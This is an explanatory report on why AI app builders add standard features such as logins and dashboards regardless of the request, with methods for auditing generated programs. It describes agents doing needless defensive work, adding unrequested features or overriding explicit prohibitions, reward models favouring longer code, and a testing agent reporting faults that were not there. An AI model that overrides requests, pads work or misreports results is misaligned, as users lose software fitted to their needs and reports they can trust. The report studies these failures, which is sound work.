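# Template matching in AI-generated software and how to test for it

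## What template matching is

Template matching, in AI-generated software, means producing features because they are common in software of that kind, with little dependence on what the user asked for. A feature is any part or behaviour of a program that a user or reviewer can identify, such as a login page or a search box. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a recipe book to keep on one kitchen tablet, and the result has user accounts and a page of usage charts. Those extras may reflect something in the request, or they may turn up in nearly everything the system builds. Both explanations fit the same finished program, so inspecting that program alone will not settle the matter. (Image processing has an older, unrelated technique of the same name.)

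### From request to program

The core of such a system is a large language model, a program trained on text and code to predict what text comes next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses such a model to write software. Codex assembles a prompt, which the system converts into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the system converts them back into text. The result is either a final answer to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops calling tools. The main product is usually the code on the user's disk, which the final message only reports on.

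A harness is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and files to work on. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

The harness matters because the request (everything the user tells the system about the software they want) is only part of what the model receives. Codex puts general instructions, a list of tools, a description of permissions and a note on the working folder in the prompt, then adds the user's message at the end. Each item also has a role that determines its priority, and the system and developer roles rank above the user's. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that if Claude follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit, the rule may have come from text that the harness inserted.

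Many app builders, the products that turn a description into a running website or application, begin from a starter project, a set of ready-made files that exists before the model writes anything. Builder.io's documentation page *Project templates* recommends these for common patterns such as landing pages, dashboards and CRUD apps. According to Singh, Kankani and Kozlov in *Deploy your own AI vibe coding platform*, Cloudflare's open-source builder, VibeSDK, keeps a store of templates that it customises instead of generating every file. It can also cache popular responses, so a request for a to-do list app may get a stored answer instead of a newly generated one. Starter projects differ in what they include. Laravel, a conventional web framework, advertises kits that supply an application with authentication "out of the box", while Builder.io's default template adds a login when the user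 prompts for one.

Many people now make software this way without reading the code. Computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named the practice "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, describing a style in which the programmer accepts every change and can "forget that the code even exists". Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025 (The Jordan Times, *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary*, 2025). Programmers are less hands-off in practice than this description suggests. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers at work and found that their prompts mixed vague aims with detailed technical specifications.

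Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, reviewed 63 articles and posts and tried six tools to map the stages from prompt to preview to deployment. They say that when the aims are vague, the model fills the gaps during code generation with assumptions about layout, content and function. They call the results "probabilistic defaults". They focus on visual sameness across the web, but the same step also determines whether a program has a login page.

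### Standard features and the harbour request

A standard feature appears across many kinds of application. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before granting access to a system's resources. Most people encounter it as a login page. CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four basic operations on stored records, and a "CRUD app" consists largely of forms and lists for performing them. A dashboard is a screen that shows the state of something at a glance, usually through charts and summary figures.

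None of these is wrong in itself. Of the four projects that Sarkar and Drosos followed closely, two included user accounts and a third added features for members of an existing gaming site. The fourth, an animated diagram, did not need a login. Four projects are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why a system that often supplies accounts will often be right.

One example will serve throughout. A harbour office wants a screen for its public noticeboard, and its request lists five requirements:

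1. The program reads tide times from a file.
2. It shows today's times.
3. It changes to the next day at midnight.
4. People can read it from five metres away.
5. It works offline.

The request contains nothing about accounts. The harbour, the request and all later results for it are invented to illustrate the reasoning, so they are not evidence about any real product.

The screen needs no login because passers-by only look at it, and no form for editing records because the file supplies the data. Some unnamed features do follow from the program's purpose. For example, it needs a clock to change the display at midnight. This is an implied feature, and a reviewer should accept it just as they accept the tide times.

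### A definition in terms of probability

The same request can yield different programs on different runs, so it makes sense to speak of the probability that a feature appears. Write P(F | R) for the probability that a program generated for request R contains feature F. Write P(F) for the average of that probability over all the requests the system receives, with common requests counting for more. Template matching is then the condition

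P(F | R) ≈ P(F)

across requests whose needs for F differ. Knowing what the user asked for tells an observer almost nothing about whether the feature will be there.

Suppose a builder puts a login page into 70 of every 100 programs it makes across all requests. If 68 of 100 runs on the harbour request also have one, whether a program gets a login page hardly depends on the request. If only 3 of 100 do, it depends on the request a great deal. The same is true if a members' club asks for private pages and gets a login page in all 100 runs.

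The condition has to hold across requests with different needs because a single match can be an accident. Some requests leave the need for a login uncertain, and a rate of 70% on one of those would be unremarkable. A high P(F) can also be justified, since a builder whose customers mostly want internal business tools has good reason to produce many login pages. It is a problem only when the rate stays high for requests that give no reason for a login page.

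Dependence also comes in degrees. A system might register that the harbour office wants a web application, supply whatever web applications usually have, and ignore the rest of the request. Its output would then differ from its output for a command-line tool, but only because the request names a different kind of software. To detect this, outputs should be compared across requests for the same kind of software as well as across all requests. Template matching in this sense does not require copying. A system may write entirely new code for a login page even though nothing in the harbour office's request led it to include one.

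### Defaults, additions and overrides

A feature that does not come from the request can stand in three different relations to it.

A shorter version of the harbour request might be "Make a tide screen for our noticeboard." This doesn't specify the typeface, the colours, the data source or whether anyone logs in, so the system fills in these details with defaults. Every program needs defaults, and good ones save the user from answering tedious questions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get them right. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), left some out of each prompt and checked whether the outputs still met them. In 41.1% of cases, the model satisfied a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for requirements about format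 and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather.

So a default can be a sensible guess, but a fragile one. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, requirements missing from the prompt were almost twice as likely as stated ones to show a drop of more than 20%. The models were from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation and none of the tasks involved building an application, so the percentages will not carry over to current app builders. The pattern is still instructive, because conventions that suit nearly everyone are easier to guess than needs that arise only in particular circumstances. Adding a login page to a noticeboard would be an example of guessing such a need wrongly.

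This report calls a design choice a default if the prompt did not specify it, even when the choice is a bad one. People sometimes describe a bad default as though the system had disobeyed. Shin and colleagues, for example, write of defaults that "override" a regional preference. In their example of a landing page for a Japanese retail chain, the models produced a sparse, minimalist layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information. The layout may well be a poor choice, but it is still a default because the prompt did not ask for density.

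Suppose the program meets all five requirements in the full request and also adds a login page for staff. This is an unrequested addition to a detailed request. Like the short version, the full request doesn't mention accounts, but it gives far more evidence about what the user needs, and a user who lists five requirements may reasonably expect the list to be complete. However, the office may have forgotten that somebody has to replace the tide file each year, and might welcome a protected page for doing so. To judge an addition, reviewers have to judge the purpose of the request, and two careful reviewers can disagree. The case against the addition is stronger if it interferes with a listed requirement, as it would if the login expired overnight and the screen failed to change at midnight.

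Such additions do occur. *RealBench* (2026) tests models on whole code repositories, and one of the error types it lists is a program that includes unnecessary features but lacks important required ones. In one instance, the generated code offered only basic management functions, such as creating and deleting collections.

They can also make developers less satisfied with the result. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which coding agents add defensive work, such as extra checks, backups and repeated tests, that a fact in the task has already made pointless. Twenty developers rated 800 runs, all of which had completed the task. Runs with unneeded work scored 2.58 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.85 for the others. Developers would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the runs with unneeded work and 78% of the others. In the runs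 with unneeded work, a fact clearly ruled it out. There may be no such fact against a staff login for the harbour screen, so the effect of a debatable addition is probably smaller.

Finally, suppose the office adds "No accounts and no login" to its request. If a login page appears anyway, that is an override, a standard feature produced although the request rules it out. A reviewer can call this a failure without judging what a harbour office would want, because the program contradicts the request. The page may have come from the starter project or from a harness instruction that outranked the user's, which affects where the blame lies but not whether the program failed. Only overrides are this clear, so a count of "unwanted features" that combines all three kinds will mix plain failures with reasonable guesses.

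### Comprehension as behaviour

The opposite of template matching is some kind of comprehension, which needs a modest definition before anyone can test for it. Here, a system comprehends a request to the extent that the features it produces change when the need changes, whether or not the need is familiar. If the harbour office explains that each skipper must see private berth bookings, the software should include accounts, and it should no longer include them if the office drops that need.

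Luo and colleagues built their test on the same idea. They wrote 200 pairs of programming tasks, the two members of each pair differing in a single fact, and they phrased the fact as a statement about the world ("this is the final version") and never as an order to leave something out. An agent therefore had to infer from the fact that the extra work was pointless. Their measure, evidence responsiveness, compares how often the extra work occurs with the fact present and with it absent:

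responsiveness = 1 − (rate with the fact ÷ rate without it)

A score of zero means the fact made no difference, which indicates template matching. A score of 100% means the fact eliminated the extra work. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 25.4% and 65.5%. All of them did less unneeded work when the fact was present, but they still did some in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs.

That is evidence against the claim that coding agents ignore what they are given. But it comes from defensive work in existing code, so it does not show how often a new application is given a login page. A low rate of extras also does not prove comprehension, since a builder that never made login pages would suit the harbour office without understanding anything about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unneeded work, 11.2%, largely because it seldom did such work in either version of a task. Claude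 Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate, 17.7%, but its rate was 51.3% when the fact was absent, so its behaviour followed the need more closely.

The condition about unfamiliar needs helps detect a system that holds one stock pattern for shops, another for blogs and a third for booking sites, and switches between them on a keyword. Its features would change with the request, so on ordinary requests it would appear to tailor the software to the user's needs. The template matching should show when no ready pattern exists for the request, such as software for a public screen that nobody touches.

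All of this concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model understands anything inwardly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on that question. One side raises the symbol-grounding problem, the objection that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire meaning, as if someone were trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), "understanding" has no agreed rigorous definition, and a model may lack it on accounts that require suitable internal representations, however it behaves. Other researchers look for those representations directly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ties understanding to internal structure, for example a compact "circuit" that connects facts the model would otherwise have to memorise. Internal and behavioural evidence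 can conflict in a coding product, since a model might have every such structure and still put a login page on the noticeboard because an instruction in the harness called for one.

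## Why models favour common features

Even without a harness or a starter project, a model may put a login page on the harbour noticeboard. The simplest explanation is that the model fills gaps in the request with features that such programs usually have. Later training can strengthen this tendency. It may also teach the model that bigger programs score better, though the evidence for that is indirect.

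### Filling gaps from training frequencies

The first stage of training produces a base model from a vast collection of text and code. If most web applications in that collection have accounts, a base model that has started writing a web application will give a high probability to the files and functions that accounts need. The request shifts those probabilities, and more informative wording shifts them more.

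Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the two influences combine. Take the short harbour request, "Make a tide screen for our noticeboard", and two invented numbers. Suppose 70% of comparable programs have a login, and suppose this wording is twice as likely to accompany a program without a login as a program with one. The odds of a login are then

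(0.7 / 0.3) × (1 / 2) = 1.17

which is a probability of 54%. The wording counted against the login and brought the probability down from 70%, but not below half.

A system that chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities will include a login in about 54 of 100 runs, while one that always takes the most likely option will include it in all 100. Now suppose the wording is five times as likely to accompany a program without a login as one with a login. The odds of a login fall to 0.47 and the probability to 32%, so the system that always takes the most likely option never includes one. Real systems usually fall between the two, because they pick tokens with some randomness but favour the likely ones.

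The system that always picks the most likely option can seem to ignore the request when it doesn't. In this example, the output stays the same if the wording favours a program without a login by any factor below 2.33 (0.7 / 0.3). A reviewer who tried several mildly worded requests would get a login page every time and might conclude that the wording had no effect, when one more hint would have removed the page.

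Whether a login is likely also depends on which programs count as comparable. Perhaps 70% of all web applications have a login, but perhaps only 5% of those made for screens on public display do. Starting from 5%, the wording would have to favour a login by a factor of more than 19 for the most likely program to include one. A model that classifies the noticeboard as a public display may therefore leave the login out without any further hint.

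The common feature isn't necessarily a bad guess, either. At 54%, adding the login is right slightly more often than it is wrong. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. If an unwanted login is twice as harmful to the user as a missing one, the system should add a login only when the probability that it is wanted exceeds 67%, so it should leave the login off the harbour screen. Always choosing the most likely option treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

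Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) ran the nearest test of this account on web pages in *Mine, Sample, Render*. They gave 100 page requests to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, supplied the text and images, and generated ten pages per request. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. Ten GPT-5.5 pages amounted to about 2.2 different structures and 2.4 different appearances. The researchers then extracted a list of design attributes from an existing collection of pages, drew combinations at random according to how often they occurred, and told the model to use them. The scores rose to 4.0 and 4.1 when the attributes came from simple synthetic pages, and to 3.3 and 3.5 when they came from more realistic ones. The model could evidently build less common pages, but rarely did so without these instructions.

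A smaller experiment in the same paper resembles the login example more closely. The researchers asked a model for weather reports for ten cities and checked how many of the real combinations of conditions appeared. Reports written from the prompt alone covered 21% of them. Putting the whole collection of earlier reports in the prompt raised this only to 24%. Drawing the conditions at random first and then asking for a matching report raised it to 68%. In the examples for Phoenix, Arizona, every generated report described a hot day, although the real sample included warm and rainy ones. The model favoured the most likely conditions even when the prompt contained evidence of how often each occurred.

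Neither experiment counted features such as logins or compared the output with the model's own training data. They show that models repeatedly fill gaps in the same way, but not that training frequencies determine what the models add. A result from Luo and colleagues concerns working software but has the same limitation. When a task did not specify how much of a precaution was required, the rate of unnecessary work rose by up to 68.7 percentage points.

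The frequency of these features may also be changing. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models used snake_case (joining words with underscores) more than humans did when solving programming-contest problems. Human contest code tends to be terse, so this may only mean that the models learned from more ordinary code. But the share of snake_case function names in Python repositories linked to research papers also rose, from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of these naming trends began before language models were common, but if models caused even part of the rise, later models will learn from code that already reflects earlier models' habits. The same could happen with login pages.

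### Typicality bias

Further stages of training turn the base model into a useful assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The main model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as.

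According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, the people doing the comparing introduce a bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

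Here r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. The number α measures the strength of the bias. Training maximises this reward minus β times the drift from the base model, and the best solution to that problem is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

With no bias, γ is 1 and the base model's preferences among equally useful responses stay the same. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising the probabilities to that power exaggerates the differences between them.

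If we treat the harbour screens with and without a login as two single responses that raters find equally useful, and set γ to 5, the odds of a login rise from 1.17 to 1.17⁵, or about 2.2. This raises the probability of a login from 54% to 68%. With the stronger hint, the probability falls from 32% to 2%. As γ grows, the model approaches the system that always takes the most likely option. Typicality bias therefore pushes the output further in whichever direction the base model already leaned, whether towards a login or away from one.

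Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. A response that was fairly typical relative to its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one that was fairly untypical. In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparison did not hold correctness constant, and a GPT-4 model supplied the judgements in one of the datasets.

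The bias might not come only from people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models and found that most scored frequent English words higher than rare ones. The proposed explanation is that a reward model usually starts out as a language model and may carry over a preference for common words. In that case, a reward model could favour the typical answer even if its raters did not.

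The formula is also difficult to apply to whole programs, because it uses the probability of the complete response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token. The difference may be slight for a joke or a short answer, but it could reverse the prediction for software. Every extra line makes the complete program less probable, so typicality bias would favour short programs if it depended on total probability. If it depended on the average, it could favour programs padded with stock parts, because highly predictable code, such as login code, can raise the average. The paper's experiments on variety don't settle this, since they covered poems, stories, jokes, simulated dialogue and similar tasks.

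The assumption of equal usefulness is also less likely to hold in software. Many jokes about coffee are equally good, but a login on a public noticeboard is a nuisance, and a rater who notices will mark it down. This explanation works best for features whose drawbacks a rater would miss.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, for example five jokes instead of one. In creative writing this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, which suggests that models can still give less typical answers after training. Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

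### How much the outputs converge

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues report the best-known measurements of how similar models' answers are. They chose 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto, and sampled 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word.

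These scores are far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired answers, partly because answers to different questions share neither topic nor vocabulary. Their paper now gives that range only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pairing answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the first comparison implied.

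Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so this figure might accurately reflect human habit. Neither study has a sample of human answers that could settle this. Similarly, a finding that 80% of generated programs have a login page would mean little unless we knew how many human developers would have included one given the same requests.

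The most detailed evidence on code comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They compared 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, three of which involved code, using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, and another 4% during preference training. The general-purpose version lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages.

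This counts against typicality bias as the main cause, at least in the reasoning version, where most of the narrowing came before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training examples, which came from two teacher models. A model trained this way could pick up its teachers' tendency to add login pages even if no human rater had favoured them. Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied output than the data they should match.

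Part of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues separated wrong answers from correct ones and found that narrowing among correct solutions accounted for 38% of the loss on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, two collections of short programming exercises. On a test of following instructions, it accounted for 83%. So training on short functions seems to have removed more wrong answers than correct alternatives. But an exercise that asks for one function leaves little room for unrequested features, whereas a whole application leaves plenty, and many different versions would satisfy the same request.

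Two studies of whole interfaces did find convergence in appearance. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examined 73 vibe-coded websites whose makers had an incentive to be original. Six house styles covered 64 of the sites, and the full set amounted to roughly a dozen distinct designs. *Design Theater* (2026) compared 120 interfaces from five tools and found that different tools converged on similar layouts when given the same prompt. Neither study separates the model's effect from that of the product around it. *One Tool, One Taste?* attributes the defaults to both the platform's templates and components and the model's learned visual habits.

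### Whether training rewards bigger programs

Suppose a rater spends a few minutes comparing two versions of the harbour screen, one that shows only the tides and one that adds accounts, charts and a settings page. The second may look better because it offers more. If enough raters prefer it, the reward model will learn to score extra features highly, and the main model will learn to supply them. This is a conjecture, and the studies that come closest to testing it measure code length, not the number of features.

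The most relevant study is *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Its data come from Arena, where users describe a website, receive a version from each of two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers trained reward models on such votes, then used them to train a model that writes websites. One reward model read the code, while another saw only a record of an AI agent clicking through the finished site. Training with the second produced code that was 35.7% shorter, with fewer failed builds and comparable quality.

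A reward model that scores code can evidently encourage extra length that does little for the user. This does not establish the conjecture, because the longer code may have had the same features, written less concisely. And since both reward models were trained on people's votes, the extra length probably has more to do with the first model's input than with people wanting more features.

Research on prose offers a possible mechanism. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that raters often favour longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, and that reward models learn this preference. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, considers it plausible that this bias contributes to verbose code. It gives another possible cause, a flaw in a widely used training algorithm that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones, but notes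 that researchers have not directly studied how either affects code quality. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), some mixtures of rewards made solutions to short exercises much longer without making them more accurate, so length can grow under automatic rewards too.

Direct evidence about what raters want from applications is sparse. *WebCraftBench* (2026) describes a case in which a person preferred a polished application that crashed on its main function to a plainer one that worked. This is a single case, and it concerns polish rather than extra features.

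However, both developers and scoring schemes can penalise unneeded work. Developers in Luo and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to runs that included it, and the same paper cites research in which overengineering was a leading reason developers reverted code written by agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets out a rubric for coding agents that deducts points for unrelated changes, unnecessary dependencies and anything the user prohibited. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained with extra rewards for coding style and a penalty on the length of its work.

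These findings could be compatible with the conjecture, because the raters are in different positions. A developer who reviews a change to an existing project has to maintain whatever the agent adds, while someone who compares two new websites for a few minutes does not. If training does reward extra features, it is more likely to do so through quick comparisons of new websites.

### Telling the causes apart

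The three causes change the odds in different ways, so their effects should be distinguishable. In the formula for preference training, a fixed bonus for programs with an extra feature multiplies the odds of that feature by a constant. In the table, that constant is 3, and γ is still 5 for typicality bias. The table also adds an uncommon extra, a graph of tide heights, which 10% of comparable programs have and the request doesn't hint at. All the numbers are invented.

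| Cause at work | Login, weak hint against it | Login, strong hint against it | Tide graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frequencies alone | 54% | 32% | 10% |
| Frequencies sharpened by typicality bias | 68% | 2% | almost 0% |
| Frequencies plus a reward for extra features | 78% | 58% | 25% |

Typicality bias makes common features more common and rare ones rarer, so it should also cause omissions. If few programs change their display at midnight, a model with a strong bias may leave that change out of the harbour screen when the request only implies it. A reward for extra features would not cause omissions, and would add unusual extras along with the usual ones. Counting missing features is therefore as useful as counting superfluous ones. Some programs in *RealBench* had unnecessary features but lacked required ones. This is hard to explain by a reward for extras alone, although the required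 features might also be missing because the task was too difficult for the model.

The causes also act at different times. The effect of training frequencies should already appear in the base model, while the other two should appear only after the later stages. With an open family such as Olmo 3, a researcher could have every published copy write the same small program, then count the features at each stage. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so they would need a different kind of prompt, such as the opening lines of a project's description file. Outsiders cannot access the earlier stages of closed models such as GPT-5.5, so they can only compare the finished model's output across requests with different hints.

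## Comparing what was requested with what was built

An audit gives reviewers a consistent way to identify and count superfluous or missing features. The reviewer splits the request into requirements, lists the program's features and labels each feature as requested, implied, unrequested or an override. Any requirement the program does not meet is an omission. Because an audit covers only one program, reviewers need repeated runs to find out how often a feature appears.

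### Splitting the request

A reviewer should be able to check each requirement. "It works offline" is easy to check by disconnecting the harbour screen from the network and restarting it. "People can read it from five metres away" is harder to check, because the reviewer needs a tape measure and a few volunteers, and has to decide what lighting to test in.

Adjectives in a request are harder to check. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *From (Elementary) Mathematical Data Model Schemas to Safe Blazor Web Applications*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a "safe" web application to keep records of people and their parents. Claude's version had encrypted connections, protection against forged form submissions and several other security measures. A reviewer could count all of these as requested because of the word "safe", or only the ones that seem necessary for safety. It is better to decide what "safe"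 covers before looking at the program, since afterwards it is tempting to stretch the word to fit what was built.

The number of requirements also depends on how finely the reviewer splits the request. For *WebCraftBench*, three models each drew up a checklist for every request, one of them merged the lists by majority vote, and human experts checked the result. The 369 web application requests yielded 5,088 criteria, with between 2 and 77 per request and an average of 13.8. The checklists leave out anything absent from the request. An automatic method in *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) wrote an average of 23.5 test cases per application, while the reference set for the same 101 applications averaged 6.4. Scores based on such different lists are not comparable, so comparing programs requires using the same list for all of them.

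### Listing the features

The reviewer should run the program as well as read its code, because code can contain a feature in name only. Some modules in *RealBench* had the right names and attributes, but their bodies contained only "pass", a Python instruction that does nothing. One automated check in *WebCoderBench* (2026) might accept such a module, because its prompt tells a model to look for each requested function even if it is "just a function to be implemented". The check also covers only what the user asked for, so it would not detect a login the user didn't request.

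People who judge from code alone can make similar mistakes. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), researchers had a model write requirements from existing code, deliberately including some that the code did not meet. Evaluators who looked at excerpts of the code often judged that it met these too. The code may have met a few of them by accident, but running the program would have shown whether it did.

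In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) thoroughly tested 48 projects built with Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, three tools that put a coding agent inside a code editor. They installed each application from its own instructions, clicked through it in a browser, sent test requests to the server and restarted it to see whether saved data survived. They also ran the agent's own tests and inspected the folders. A reviewer testing the harbour screen as thoroughly would unplug the network cable, set the clock to just before midnight and deliberately damage the tide file.

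That routine is meant to find unmet requirements. To find unrequested features as well, the reviewer should open every page and menu, then search the code for database tables, background tasks and pages that no menu links to. If an AI agent operates the application, a person should confirm any omissions it reports. The testing agent in *From Runnable to Shippable* was wrong in 5 of 40 checks, each time reporting a fault in an application that worked.

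Dividing the work also helps. For *RealBench*, a tool wrote a description of each generated repository, one person corrected the description, and another compared it with the original requirements. A reviewer who lists the features before reading the request isn't looking for particular ones, so may be less likely to overlook those that don't belong.

Finally, the reviewer needs a rule for what counts as one feature. A simple rule is to group parts that would be useless on their own, so a login page, a logout button and a password reset count as one login feature. The harbour screen's internal clock counts as part of the change at midnight, although it would be an implied feature if the reviewer listed it separately.

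### Deciding what is implied

A feature is implied if the software would fail to serve its stated purpose without it. The harbour screen's purpose is to tell people the right tide times for the day. If the tide file is missing or damaged, a program with no error message might go blank or keep showing yesterday's times, and a skipper might rely on the wrong times. The error message is therefore implied. The definition has to cover failures caused by foreseeable problems as well as failures in normal use, or hardly any safeguard would count as implied.

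The staff login is a harder case, because the screen would eventually fail if nobody could replace the yearly tide file. But the office can copy a new file onto the machine, so the screen can serve its purpose without a login or a form for editing the times. A login would be necessary if the request said that staff would type in corrections at a keyboard beside the noticeboard, because any passer-by could otherwise change the tide times.

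The screen does not need a separate dark mode, although the case for one is stronger than it first appears because people may read the board at night. A single high-contrast design would work both day and night.

The application that Claude built for Mancas and Mancas contains an even harder case. Claude added a check that nobody's year of birth is later than their year of death. Mancas and Mancas describe this as a common-sense rule that was not in their request, and they were "very pleasantly surprised" by it. Whether the application would fail without the check depends on how the reviewer states its purpose. If the purpose is only to store people's details, the application would work without it. But the request also listed rules to keep out impossible records, such as a person who is their own ancestor. Keeping out such records is evidently part of the purpose, and on that reading the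 request implies the check.

The request came close to stating that death cannot precede birth. It defined a dead person's age as the year of death minus the year of birth, and it required ages between 0 and 140. A death before birth would give a negative age, so this was already ruled out for people. At most, the check added something for "neutral" entries, such as armies and international bodies, which one of the formulas exempts from the age limit. Reviewers should therefore look for consequences of the written requirements before they credit a system with common sense or accuse it of adding things.

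In the same run, Claude also changed three names, for example from "Mother" to "MotherId", and Mancas and Mancas had it change them back. The request had specified these names, so the changes are closer to overrides than to additions.

A feature counts as unrequested if the user didn't ask for it, even if the user likes it. People often welcome features that they don't need, such as a charming tide chart. A reviewer can record separately that the user liked the feature.

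### Precision and recall

Suppose the harbour office's program has the ten features in this table, but its text is too small to read from five metres.

| Feature | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads tide times from a file | Requested | First requirement |
| Shows today's times | Requested | Second requirement |
| Changes to the next day at midnight | Requested | Third requirement |
| Works offline | Requested | Fifth requirement |
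| Error message for a missing or damaged file | Implied | Old times could mislead a skipper |
| Login | Unrequested | Staff can replace the file without it |
| Edit form | Unrequested | The file supplies the data |
| Charts | Unrequested | The times are enough |
| Settings page | Unrequested | Passers-by have nothing to adjust |
| Dark mode | Unrequested | One high-contrast design would do |

Two measures from research on search engines summarise the result. Precision is the share of the program's features that the request justifies:

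precision = (requested features + implied features) / all features = (4 + 1) / 10 = 50%

Recall is the share of the requirements that the program meets:

recall = requirements met / all requirements = 4 / 5 = 80%

Precision is calculated from features and recall from requirements, because one feature may meet two requirements and one requirement may take several features. In this version, recall covers only what the request states. A reviewer could add "reports a damaged file" to the list of requirements, which would make recall 5/6, or 83%. Either version is reasonable if the reviewer chooses it in advance and applies it to every program.

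Neither number is very useful alone. A program that only read the tide file would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Another program might meet every requirement but make the tide times hard to find among twenty extra features. Researchers often combine the two numbers in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The harbour program scores 0.62. A program with 80% precision and 50% recall would get the same score, but the office would have different complaints about it.

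Precision also counts all extras equally. Dark mode lowers it as much as the login does, although the login could keep people from seeing the tides. The result also depends on how the reviewer groups features. Counting the login page, logout button and password reset separately would lower precision to 5/12, or 42%. Overrides need a separate count, because precision would still be 50% if the request had ruled out the login. The labelled list should therefore accompany the scores.

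### Agreement between reviewers

Suppose a second reviewer audits the same program. This reviewer accepts the edit form as implied, because the office may need to correct a misprint, but considers the error message unnecessary. Each reviewer has called five features unrequested, and both classify eight of the ten features the same way.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

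κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When features are classified only as unrequested or not, each reviewer marked half of them unrequested. By chance, both reviewers would say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 of cases and no in another 0.5 × 0.5, so chance agreement is 0.5. With observed agreement of 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

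The value of kappa depends on the set of labels. Each reviewer called four features requested, one implied and five unrequested. Treating those as three separate labels lowers chance agreement to 0.42 and raises kappa to 0.66. Kappa is also unstable for a list this short. Two more disagreements would lower it from 0.6 to 0.2 if each reviewer's totals stayed the same.

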